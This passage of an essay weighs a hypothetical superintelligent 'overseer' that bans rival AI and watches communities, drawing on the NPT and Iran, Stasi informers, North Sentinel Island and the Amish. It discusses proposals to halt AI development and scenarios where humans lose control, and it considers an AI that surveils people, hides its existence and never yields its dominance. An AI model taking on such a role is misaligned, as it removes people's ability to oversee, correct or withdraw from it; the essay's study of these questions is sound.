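South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while its government feared Soviet and Cuban forces in the region. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to dismantle them. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and two years later de Klerk told parliament what the country had built and destroyed. By then the Cubans had left Angola and his government wanted to end its isolation. Many people also suspect it did not want a black-majority government to inherit the bombs. The country kept its nuclear power station and a research reactor that makes isotopes for hospitals around the world, so its engineers kept most of their field.

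North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced in 1993 that it would leave, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the announcement and claimed that one more day's notice was enough. Many governments deny that it left lawfully. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006 and has not disarmed despite years of sanctions.

South Africa gave up its bombs once it felt safe without them, which suggests that many communities would accept an overseer's ban on the strongest technology without much regret. A reliable overseer would also have removed India's fear of China. Whether it could have answered India's charge of "nuclear apartheid" depends on whether some communities would still rank above others under the overseer.

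### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

In May 2026, the treaty's members ended a four-week review conference without agreement for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft forward because he saw that there was no consensus. A major obstacle was the draft's statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities subject to inspection.

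In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes the conference's failure to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. Viet said more than one section of the draft had caused difficulties. He called a third failure disastrous.

The attacks began in June 2025, and a second war broke out in February 2026. The IAEA calculates that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the June attacks. The agency does not know what has happened to that uranium since. In September 2026, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. When the board met again in November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr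 in the previous quarter, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Iranian lawmakers introduced an urgent bill to leave the treaty during the 2026 war. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee, calls membership meaningless because it did not protect Iran from nuclear powers. He insists that Iran still does not intend to build a bomb. In Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, a Russian report from late November, the committee's chairman says parliament will quickly pass a withdrawal law if Iran's leaders decide to leave.

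As Rezaei points out, the treaty offers a country that renounces nuclear weapons access to technology and a promise of disarmament, but no guarantee that anybody will defend it. An overseer would offer that guarantee, so its bargain would be better for a country that mainly wants to be safe.

### Why one rival is too many

The treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside it. A world with nine nuclear powers is more dangerous than one with five, but nearly every other country still keeps its promise not to build them.

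An overseer might not survive one such failure. If a community builds a system that can disable the overseer, the overseer can enforce the code only as long as that community allows. Even if the builders are peaceful, a thief or a later government could take over their system, or it could malfunction and attack on its own.

The overseer therefore has to stop a potential rival while the rival is still much weaker, and it has to consider what communities could do together. Suppose the overseer has a strength of 100 and can defeat anything weaker, but a thousand communities in its star system might combine their machines. If strengths add up, each community must stay below 0.1, a thousandth of the overseer's strength. The strengths of real machines would not add up so neatly, and the overseer might prevent a coalition from forming. Even so, the limit on each community could still be far below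 the overseer's own strength.

If the overseer grows stronger, it can raise the limit and let communities build more powerful machines than earlier generations were allowed to. But communities can never catch up, because the overseer must always stay ahead of them.

### Proposed limits on Earth

Some people already want to stop anyone on Earth from building a superintelligence, at least for a time. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments jointly slow research into better algorithms while they keep building data centres. They also want the ideas behind that research to be public. Without the slowdown, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

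Some readers doubted that the delay would hold. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but a researcher might discover a method efficient enough to run on a modest computer. Once the idea had spread, nobody could take it back. One reader therefore wanted to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another, much as governments restrict nuclear secrets. Others replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Nuclear inspectors also have to deal with knowledge that cannot be taken back. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that no war short of a nuclear one could destroy Iran's nuclear capability.

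In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should prepare for a much longer stop. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and expect that humans would lose control of any superintelligence built with present methods and probably die out. They propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means, such as controls on specialised chips, to monitor dangerous AI work anywhere and halt it on demand. Governments would eventually use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades, and they rate their own plan as carrying a medium risk of locking in bad values or institutions.

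A Halt would apply to every country equally, so Singh's charge would have less force against it. The charge applies much better to another plan that Barnett and Scher describe and advise against, in which the United States races to build the strongest AI and takes control of its development everywhere. That plan would recreate the treaty's inequality, with one privileged country instead of five.

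An overseer must forbid rivals for as long as it exists. A moratorium can end when scientists have solved the problem that led to it, but the overseer's reason for the ban would remain even if everyone knew how to build rivals safely, because a perfectly controlled machine could still help its owners overpower their neighbours.

### Makers and greater minds

Technological independence can be an ideal even for people who have no interest in power. Gandhi urged Indians to spin and wear their own cotton instead of buying cloth from British mills. He cared about who made the cloth and who depended on whom, even when the imported cloth was cheaper. Spinning wheels would not threaten an overseer, so a village that lived by this ideal could keep making its own cloth.

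The engineering community with forty large factories might have a more ambitious ideal, to build the best machine that anyone can build. Its children would learn that the best machine in their star system already exists and that the code forbids anyone to equal it. They could still have long and inventive careers. But an engineer who hoped that her people would one day build something with no superior would have to give up that hope or redirect it to bridges or musical instruments, say, where the overseer has no reason to hold anyone back.

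Other communities might want to create minds greater than any human mind. Forethought's conditions are that such a mind either share the overseer's aims or be unable to interfere. If the mind is a machine, its designers can treat these conditions as engineering requirements.

They become much more intrusive when people want to enlarge their own minds. A woman who made herself a little more intelligent every year might eventually become able to threaten the overseer. She would then have to prove that she shared its aims, or accept restraints that left her harmless. Churches and governments have often demanded the right beliefs, but they could only hear what people said they believed. The overseer might have to examine her mind to be sure. Even if she had no wish to harm anybody, her growth might depend on agreeing with the overseer.

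Some people may also refuse to depend on any machine they did not build. They may want nothing more advanced than a tractor, so the ban never stops them from making anything. But their safety depends on the overseer, a machine they cannot repair, replace or switch off. Unlike an engineer who wants to build a rival and is stopped by the code, they lose out because the overseer exists.

Under an overseer, even a voluntary promise not to build such machines would mean less. Singh wrote that restraint has to arise from strength, a claim that suited India after it had tested five bombs. Yet South Africa's decision impressed people partly because it had bombs to give up. If a community's founders vowed never to make a machine that could rule other people, their descendants could keep the vow for ever under an overseer, but nobody could tell whether they would have kept it if they had been free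 to break it.

### How much stays open below the limit

A defender of the overseer could reply that all this concerns a tiny part of technology. Communities could still build starships, cure diseases and make machines far beyond anything that exists today. The treaty works in much the same way. Most of the about thirty countries with nuclear power stations have no nuclear weapons, and few of their citizens seem to regard this as a loss of independence. Article III also requires inspections to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development, and a code could have a similar rule.

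The reply works well for technology far from the limit and less well close to it, because the same machine is often both useful and dangerous. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, which needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. By the time uranium reaches 60 per cent, well over nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb is done. The 2015 agreement with Iran therefore limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent to leave a safe margin.

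An AI system that finds new medicines by searching through millions of possible molecules might, with some changes, search for flaws in the overseer's defences. The overseer would then have to limit the medical system or check how people used it. It could judge which uses to restrict more accurately than human negotiators, since it would understand the technology better. But a community might have to take the overseer's word that a harmless-looking project was dangerous, because an explanation could teach people how to attack the overseer.

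So the reply satisfies people who want good tools, and probably most people who want to invent them, but not people who think a free people should decide for itself how far its science goes. They would find a generous limit easier to bear than a strict one, but they would still object that someone else had set it.

### Whether the overseer could supply what it forbids

If a community needed a more powerful machine than the code allowed, the overseer could offer to do the work itself. The treaty has a similar provision. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article V let countries without nuclear weapons obtain such explosions from countries that had them, at a low price that excluded research costs. No country ever received one. Fallout made the idea unattractive, and India chose to build its own device, which it tested in 1974 and called a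 peaceful explosion.

A more useful example is the protection that the United States has given Japan and South Korea for decades, using its nuclear weapons to deter attacks on countries that have none. Japan has lived with this arrangement and built a large nuclear power industry. But most South Koreans regularly tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own bomb. Many of them doubt that an American president would risk an American city to save Seoul. An overseer that everyone knew to be reliable would remove this doubt, so it could satisfy many people whom the American promise does not.

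Whether the overseer's help would be enough depends on why people wanted the forbidden machine. Parents of a sick child want a cure and will not much care who finds it. A community of mathematicians may want to find a proof themselves, and being given one would spoil the work for them. They could ask the overseer not to share its answers, but they would still know that it could probably finish in an afternoon what they had worked on for a century. Some would lose heart, but others would carry on, as chess players have since computers began to beat them.

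People who refuse to depend on somebody else's machine would be worse off with every gift they accepted from the overseer. If it ran their hospital and designed their power stations, they would depend on it more than they did when it only kept the peace. It could also never give anyone a machine able to overrule it.

### No exit and no equal

Article X of the treaty gives every member the right to withdraw, so Iran's parliament can threaten to leave. India never joined, and in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with it anyway. A right of withdrawal can easily lead to a bomb, as it did in North Korea, but it also gives unhappy members a way to put pressure on the powerful ones. Communities under an overseer would not have that leverage, because they could neither refuse the ban on the strongest technology at the start nor withdraw from it later.

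The treaty's five nuclear powers also watch one another. They are often rivals, and if one abuses its position, another may have the strength and motive to resist. This has not made them fair to everybody, but it has kept any one of them from governing the rest of the world. The overseer has no equal that could resist it, because communities are barred from the strongest technology to prevent such an equal from emerging.

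On the other hand, the overseer could treat communities more equally than the treaty does. If nobody keeps special control over it, all communities face the same prohibition and receive the same protection, and no nation would resent another for keeping the bomb. The overseer could then meet Singh's demand for equal security. His charge of apartheid would no longer apply between peoples, though it would still apply, in an odd way, between all of them and a machine.

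That relation could not become more equal over time. The five nuclear-weapon states could in principle give up their weapons under Article VI, and the IAEA, which has none, would go on inspecting. But an overseer enforces the ban by being a superintelligence, the technology it forbids to others. It could not disarm without ceasing to be an overseer, so the code could not honestly include a promise like the one in Article VI.

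### Tools of one's own

In its weaker form, technological independence means that a people can make, understand and repair the tools it depends on. A people can keep this independence under an overseer that never intervenes. The spinners can keep spinning, and the engineers can keep designing machines below the limit without asking anyone for parts or advice.

A superintelligent overseer would weaken the ideal of self-reliance for a people that makes its own tools so that nobody can ever have it at their mercy. Its skills would still protect it from a supplier who raised prices or cut off deliveries, but they would no longer be enough to keep it independent of the strongest machine, however hard its engineers worked. The overseer would also weaken the hope of creating or becoming greater minds. People could go very far with it, but only as long as each new mind remained harmless to the overseer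 or loyal to its aims.

A superintelligent overseer rules out the stronger forms of the ideal. A people cannot be free to build whatever it can, because the overseer decides where it must stop. It must also depend on a machine that others made, even if it has never wanted to build anything more powerful than a tractor.

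## Surveillance in East Germany and protection of North Sentinel Island: privacy with known and unknown watchers

An overseer can enforce a ban on rival machines only if it knows what people are building, and Forethought expects that it would have to watch at least large industry and computing. Some people under it would think every day about being watched, while others might never learn that the overseer existed.

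People have lived with both known and unknown watchers. East Germans knew that the secret police had informers among them but seldom knew who the informers were. Indian patrols guard North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, and its people may not know what the patrols are for.

### More informers, less trust

In the 1980s, the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 employees and another 142,000 unofficial informers in a country of 17 million. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Because of a report, a student could lose a place at university or a worker could lose a promotion, and their relatives often suffered too.

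Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* whether the informers did damage that outlasted the regime. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already differed from those elsewhere. The three economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central government in East Berlin decided nearly everything, so these counties had the same laws. But each Stasi district office chose how densely to spy, so the counties often had different numbers of informers.

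The economists compared such neighbours. They also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, to remove the effect of purely local reasons for recruiting more informers. They measured outcomes with a survey that had followed East Germans since June 1990.

Active informers made up 0.38 per cent of a county's population on average, with a range of 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. An increase of 0.14 percentage points, or one standard deviation, lowered people's trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also made them 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote and cut their income by 84 euros a month. Lichter and colleagues kept the finding on trust in the version they published in 2021.

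The effect on trust is modest and depends on the border comparison. Across all counties, people who had lived among more informers trusted strangers slightly more. This relationship reversed only when the economists compared neighbouring counties. They had good reason to prefer that comparison, since those counties had similar voting patterns, religion and unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s. But the survey asked about trust in strangers only in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. The effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

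Every county had informers, so these figures can't show how East Germans would have fared without them. It is also hard to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of what followed. The results barely changed when Lichter and colleagues accounted for political arrests, so prison probably doesn't explain them. But people who never expected prison could still fear for their careers, and they could lose faith in others because any friend might be reporting on them. An overseer with a narrow code would ignore jokes about the government and would not need to recruit anyone's friends. The East German evidence therefore counts strongly against broad codes and human informers, but only weakly against a discreet machine.

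### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US National Security Agency's vast collection of internet data. Reading about terrorism remained legal. Penney (2016) asked in *Chilling Effects* whether people did less of it anyway.

He chose 48 articles on the English Wikipedia, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from a list of terrorism-related terms kept by the Department of Homeland Security. He added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. Views fell by almost 30 per cent immediately after the revelations. The article on Hamas distorted this figure because its readership had soared during two wars in Gaza, but without it the immediate drop was still just under 20 per cent. The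 trend also reversed, from growth of about 30,000 views a month to a decline of about 33,000 a month.

A second comparison makes it more likely that surveillance was the cause. Penney compared the 31 articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive with 25 articles on security agencies, which probably attract similar readers but give them less reason to worry. The sensitive articles lost over a quarter of their views in June, while the others lost almost none.

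The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that the study counted only desktop visits, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. The shift to phones may explain part of the long decline, but it would hardly cause a sudden drop in only one of the two groups of articles. The Signpost also mentions an earlier study, which found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5 per cent. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), by Sören Preibusch of Microsoft Research, found that people's interest in protecting their privacy rose only briefly.

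The readers who stayed away were probably afraid of looking suspicious. When Penney asked people how likely they were to avoid these subjects if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most did not expect to change much. An overseer that punished nobody for reading, and kept no list of suspects for anyone else to use, would remove most of the reason for this caution once people believed that it did neither.

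A narrow code would leave novelists and historians alone, but it could still make people nervous about studying a few sciences. The overseer would have to take an interest in anyone working towards a weapon that endangers everyone, and a physics student who is merely curious about vacuum decay reads the same papers as somebody who wants to cause it. In a community that prizes free inquiry, that nervousness would be a real harm even if no student ever got into trouble.

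### Cameras and pictures of eyes

Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024), in *Big brother*, came closer to testing a watcher whom nobody has reason to fear. Students did a visual task alone in a booth. Some had first seen a live feed from the booth's cameras and knew that somebody next door would be watching them. Each student looked at a flickering coloured pattern with one eye while a face gradually appeared to the other eye. The flickering keeps the face out of awareness for a few seconds, and the students pressed a key as soon as they could tell which side the face was on.

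The watched students noticed a face looking straight at them after 2.87 seconds on average, compared with 3.65 seconds for the unwatched students. In a later experiment with striped patterns instead of faces, the cameras made no difference, so the watched students had probably not noticed faces faster just because they were trying harder to please the experimenters. They were no more anxious after the task than before it. Nearly all called the feeling of being watched mild, and all thought it had not affected their performance. The psychologist Clara Colombatto, who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that the gap was big for an unconscious process.

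Only 46 students entered the main analysis, most of them women, and the group sizes in the article's summary are the reverse of those in its methods section. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Noticing faces sooner is also not obviously a harm. But if the result holds, being watched can alter people who are not frightened and who sincerely report that nothing has changed, so a community could not find out whether surveillance had changed its members by asking them how they feel. The watcher in this experiment was human, and a machine might have a different effect.

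Other psychologists have used pictures of eyes, which can't punish anybody. In some early experiments, people gave more money or dropped less litter when a poster showed a pair of eyes. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the generosity experiments in 2017, they found no reliable increase in what people gave. The evidence on misconduct is stronger, at least in one 2019 review that Seymour and colleagues cite, where eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent and cameras by 16 per cent. However, somebody about to steal a bicycle has a reason to worry about being caught, and a poster may simply remind him of it.

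In a much longer experiment, reported in 2012, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues used cameras and microphones to record daily life in ten households in Finland for six months, with the residents' consent. The researchers had no power over these people and no wish to correct them. Some residents still disliked being recorded and undressed out of view or had private conversations elsewhere, though most gradually grew used to the cameras. They could also stop whenever they liked, unlike people under an overseer. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a harmless watcher can impose a small, lasting burden on people who know they are being watched.

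### The island behind the patrols

North Sentinel Island is about the size of Manhattan and probably has between 50 and 200 inhabitants. They hunt, fish and gather, and no outsider understands their language. They usually shoot arrows at visitors. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, kidnapped an elderly couple and four children. All of them fell ill, the couple died, and Portman sent the children home with presents.

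An Indian regulation of 1956 bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island, and the ban now extends several kilometres out to sea. For decades officials still tried to befriend the islanders by leaving coconuts on the beach, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government stopped these trips in the 1990s, partly because the islanders probably have little resistance to common infections. Officials describe the policy since then as "eyes on, hands off". Patrols keep strangers away and check from a distance that the people are still there. After the 2004 tsunami, a helicopter flew over to look for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it.

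Some people get past the patrols. In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him to the island, and the islanders killed him. Police arrested the fishermen but no islander, and his body remained on the island. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, crossed in an inflatable boat, blew a whistle to attract attention, and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke on the beach when nobody came. Police arrested him after he returned. India enforced the ban after both breaches and used neither as a reason to resume contact.

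In practice, India has let the islanders deal with intruders by their own rules, even when this means killing them, a freedom Native American nations do not have. An overseer whose rules protected travellers might be less lenient.

The Sentinelese know that powerful strangers exist. They have seen ships and aircraft, and have made tools from the iron of a freighter that ran aground on their reef in 1981. But nobody can ask them whether they know that some of the ships are there to turn others back. As far as they can tell, their own arrows may be keeping outsiders away.

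### What a people can lose without noticing

In daily life, the Sentinelese are about as independent as any people on Earth. They have no taxes, schools or officials, and the patrols keep them safer than arrows alone could. The neighbouring Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when the British settled the islands in 1858. Disease and violence reduced them to a few dozen within about a century.

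However, the island legally belongs to India. A future government could lift the ban, or resume the visits that brought gifts of coconuts, without asking the islanders. They don't know of any vote they might have, and they have no way to object. They are still independent in the sense that they run their own lives, but they came under a higher authority long ago without being told.

Suppose a man's brother, who has the legal power to do so, sells the man's house to a kind stranger. The stranger never mentions the sale and lets the man stay for life. The man's days go on as before, but he now lives there because the stranger allows it. He has lost status, which depends on how he stands in relation to others, but he feels no loss, since that depends on what he knows and minds.

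People can also feel a loss when their status has not changed. Most of the watched students and the Finnish families kept every right they had, but some of the families still felt uncomfortable. An overseer could reduce the felt loss by being quiet and predictable, and people born under it might hardly think about it, but this would not restore a lost status. The farmers' belief that nothing stands above their village assembly would be false from the day the overseer arrived, whether or not they had heard of it.

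Hiding the overseer from communities that would hate it would take away what little influence they might have had, because people who don't know about a power can't complain about it, bargain with it or vote to change its code. Secrecy would spare their feelings, though, and the Sentinelese seem no worse off for not knowing about their watchers.

People may also discover secret surveillance later. From 1992 East Germans could read their own Stasi files, and the dissident Vera Wollenberger learned that her husband had been one of the people informing on her. She felt the injury only when she found out, but he seems to have wronged her even before then. A people that discovered an overseer had been watching it for a thousand years might likewise feel that it had been wronged all that time.

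Nobody outside North Sentinel Island knows how much the loss of status matters to the Sentinelese. An unfelt loss of status harms a way of life only if that way of life includes a claim about status. The Sentinelese may believe, like the farmers, that nobody else has authority over their land. Or they may want only to be left alone, in which case India has given them nearly all they want.

### Whether a machine that reads has intruded

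Nearly everyone agrees that Wollenberger's husband violated her privacy. It is harder to say whether an overseer would violate the farmers' privacy, because philosophers disagree about what privacy is.

On one view, people have privacy when they control information about themselves. Alan Westin gave the best-known version in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), where privacy is people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. The view explains why people who tell their friends everything may have lost no privacy, since they chose to tell. It also implies that the farmers lose privacy as soon as the overseer can look into their houses, even if it never does.

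Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected that implication in *The Right to Privacy* (1975). She argued that if my neighbour invents a device that sees through walls, I lose control over who can look at me, but he doesn't violate my right to privacy until he points it at my house. Kevin Macnish developed a similar view in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). He imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning to find a stranger holding it. If the stranger has not opened it, he has lost control of the diary for a while but has lost no privacy. On his account, people lose privacy only when somebody accesses their information. Macnish accepts that collecting information can still be dangerous or unjust for other reasons, so he does not conclude that governments may collect whatever they like.

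Macnish's description of the diary is more natural. Its owner would be relieved that the stranger had not read it, and he would have little reason for relief if he had already lost his privacy. But his relief would also depend on getting the diary back. The farmers can never take theirs back from the overseer, so they would have to rely on its restraint for the rest of their lives. They have lost something, even if Macnish is right that "privacy" is the wrong name for it. Much of what they have lost is again status, in a smaller and more intimate form.

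But the overseer would sometimes have to look, so even on Macnish's view it matters whether a machine counts as somebody. In December 2005 the American judge Richard Posner defended a programme in which government computers searched telephone calls and e-mails for signs of terrorism. He wrote in the Washington Post that this did not invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it even protected privacy by keeping people from seeing most messages.

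His critics replied that it doesn't matter whether the computer has an inner life. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2007 that a company can't excuse itself by saying that only its software reads the mail, because the company can act on whatever the software finds. A program that reads a million people's letters and reports ten of them to the police has done a censor's job, even if it felt nothing. The other 999,990 people also have reason to mind, since the program assessed their letters too.

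Posner's argument is plausible for a spam filter, but much less so for a superintelligence, which would understand a love letter better than most people do and might be sentient. The critics object mainly to what happens after the reading, so most of their objection would not apply to an overseer that never reports or acts. Such an overseer would still understand everything it read and keep it to itself. Priests and doctors also keep what they hear to themselves, and few people feel violated, but their penitents and patients usually chose to confide in them. Nobody chose to confide in the overseer, so it would be better if it understood as little as its work allowed.

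### A check that gives one answer

Forethought points to a body of research on how to build such limits into a system. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" for any arrangement that enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the result without learning how anyone voted. Similarly, a sniffer dog can show that a suitcase contains no bomb without showing what else is in it.

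Most checks reveal far more than this. A customer who shows a driving licence to prove she is old enough to enter a bar also shows the doorman her name. If she cut out her date of birth and showed him only that, he would have no reason to believe it. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Anyone who receives information can also copy it and use it for something else. A trusted inspector can avoid both problems by looking at everything and reporting only the answer, but then somebody has to watch the inspector.

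They divide a good arrangement into five parts. Whoever processes the information should not see it (input privacy), and whoever receives the answer should not be able to infer the rest of the information from it (output privacy). The receiver needs to know that the information was genuine (input verification) and the processing was correct (output verification). The people concerned need some guarantee about who can change the arrangement (flow governance).

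Trask and colleagues mention research in which physicists used ideas from cryptography to verify nuclear warheads. The research shows how a check can reveal only whether a rule was broken. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle warheads. The inspectors must confirm that each object is a real warhead and not a dummy, but its owner will not let them see how it works. Alexander Glaser, Robert Goldston and Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who opposes a single protector, published a solution in 2014.

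The inspectors begin with one warhead that they know is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a missile on duty. They will fire neutrons through it and through the object being tested, and count how many come out at each point on the far side. Those counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads the detectors with its own counts. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, the owner loads 700 there. If it lets 650 through at another, the owner loads 350. If the object is genuine, every point shows 1,000 after the test, apart from random variation, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If a dummy lets 500 through at the first point, the detector there shows 1,200, and the inspectors know that something is wrong.

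The owner could try to cheat by loading a special detector to suit the dummy. But the inspectors decide at random which detector goes behind which object, so half the time the special one goes behind the genuine warhead and reveals the cheating. After ten rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection is one in 1,024. Physicists have since tested the method on metal objects in place of warheads.

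An overseer could use checks like these in the farmers' valley. A sealed instrument in each barn might send the message "no forbidden machine here" once a day and be physically unable to send anything else. A simple instrument would understand nothing about the farmers, so Posner's argument would apply well to it. The overseer would learn one fact about each barn, and the farmers could take an instrument apart to confirm this.

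The scheme works best where somebody presents an object for inspection and everybody knows what a permitted or forbidden one looks like. The overseer would also have to find undeclared barns, which the sealed instruments can't do unless they are everywhere. It would have to recognise weapons that haven't been invented, for which no sample exists. A ban on torture inside computers is also far less exact than a count of neutrons. To tell whether a simulated person was suffering, the checking system might have to understand that person's mind, in which case the part that does the reading would again be intelligent.

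Answers that are harmless individually can also be revealing together. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so an overseer free to ask any yes-or-no questions it liked would soon know a good deal. Mathematical techniques can limit how much anyone can infer about one person from a set of statistics, but they make the answers less exact, and an overseer guarding against a weapon that could destroy everyone could not tolerate much inexactness.

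The hardest part is deciding who may change the questions. Trask and colleagues describe systems that divide control among several parties, so that none can alter the flow of information alone. Communities could each hold a share of control over the overseer's instruments, and mathematical guarantees would protect them from one another. Those guarantees would protect them less well from the overseer, which could build another instrument or look down from orbit. The farmers can check a sealed box in their own barn, but they can't check that nothing else is watching them. They would have to rely on a proof about the overseer's design, which few of them could follow.

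Trask and colleagues also warn that these tools are morally neutral. Someone can use perfectly encrypted data to manipulate people, and a precise flow of information may be ideal only for whoever designed it. For example, a check that revealed only which villagers had prayed to a forbidden god would meet all the technical requirements.

### Living unseen

Most people who value their privacy want to keep their affairs from other people, such as an employer who might see their medical records or a neighbour who might overhear a quarrel. An overseer that nobody can seize, and that passes nothing on, leaves this privacy intact as long as its checks are narrow. If it had to read every message and watch every room, it would weaken that privacy, even though neighbours would learn no more than before. The Finnish families' behaviour suggests that some people would go on hiding from a harmless watcher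 in their own homes.

Seclusion means living apart from outsiders, as the Sentinelese do and as hermits hope to. People could live this way under an overseer, perhaps more safely than ever, since they would not have to depend on patrols that a man in an inflatable boat can evade. However, distance would no longer be enough to keep outsiders' power away from a remote valley, which would be secluded only because the overseer chose to stay out of sight. This weakens seclusion only slightly, and hermits who only want to avoid visitors would hardly notice.

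Some people want more than this and hope for a place where nobody observes them at all. They cannot have it under a superintelligent overseer. Even a sealed instrument that sends one word a day is an observer of a kind, and the overseer must be able to look more closely if the word changes. Hiding the instrument would not help, because they want to actually be unobserved, and they would only believe that they were.

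Fewer communities hold this ideal than one might expect. A monk who believes that God sees his every thought already lives with a watcher, and he may find another easy to ignore. But he may also object to it more strongly than anyone if he thinks that only God has the right to look.

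## The Amish and the hill peoples of Zomia: two ways of living apart from the state

The Amish of North America and the hill peoples of mainland Southeast Asia have both kept their distance from governments. The Amish live apart from the wider world, but they pay taxes, obey most laws and believe that God gave rulers the task of keeping order. According to an influential but disputed history, many of the hill peoples moved into the mountains to get out of rulers' reach. An overseer that kept the peace and asked for nothing would therefore probably be easier for the Amish to accept than for people who had moved to escape being ruled at all.

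### A people without a sword

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Christians who baptised only adults. Catholic and Protestant governments drowned, burned or expelled them. In 1527 a group of Swiss Anabaptists met at Schleitheim and agreed that God had ordained the sword "outside the perfection of Christ". They believed that rulers hold the sword to punish the wicked and protect the good, but that a Christian may not use it, even in self-defence, or hold an office that requires it. This belief is the Anabaptist version of the doctrine of two kingdoms.

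In daily life the doctrine requires nonresistance, which means refusing to meet violence with violence. The Dordrecht Confession of 1632, which the Amish still study before baptism, tells believers to pay their taxes, pray for their rulers and flee to another country rather than fight back. Amish families tell the story of Dirk Willems, a Dutch Anabaptist who escaped from prison in 1569 across a frozen pond. When the man chasing him fell through the ice, Willems turned back and pulled him out. The authorities then burned Willems at the stake.

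The Amish are among the peoples with the least to lose from an overseer's monopoly of force. They have never claimed to be a sovereign nation, and a ban on rival superintelligences would hardly affect them, since they already do without technologies such as television. They have also flourished under the protection of a state. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, about 10,000 more than a year earlier. Their numbers double roughly every twenty years because families average five or more children and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults.

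An overseer might even remove the grounds for an old criticism of the Amish, that they can remain pacifists only because other people's children serve as soldiers. If the overseer prevented wars, nobody would have to fight on the Amish's behalf.

### Eight years of school

The Amish are more exposed to rules about children. Wisconsin once required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers in Green County kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade, and a court fined each father five dollars. Before the trial, their lawyer had suggested a compromise already in use in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. The state's school superintendent rejected the proposal.

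The Amish fathers won in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin's law had neutrality of aim, since its purpose was secular and it applied to everyone, but the Court held that such a law can still burden a religion too heavily. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, had testified that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy their community. The Court agreed that the Amish would have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant, and it found that one or two more years of school offered too little public benefit to justify this.

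The Court protected the Amish because their reasons were religious. It said that Henry Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond because he rejected his neighbours' values, would have had no such claim. The farmers who believe that nothing stands above their village assembly would get no exemption under this standard either, because their belief is political. Justice William O. Douglas objected to the distinction with good reason, since a conviction can govern a person's whole life even if it is not religious.

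Douglas also dissented because two of the three children had not been asked whether they wanted to go to high school. Frieda Yoder had testified that she opposed going, but he would not excuse the other two fathers until their children had been heard. A child, he argued, might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. He cited one Pennsylvania church that had lost 30 per cent of its young people. Fewer seem to leave now, but even a loss of 15 per cent would mean that thousands of people in each generation have to make a living outside the community with only eight years of school.

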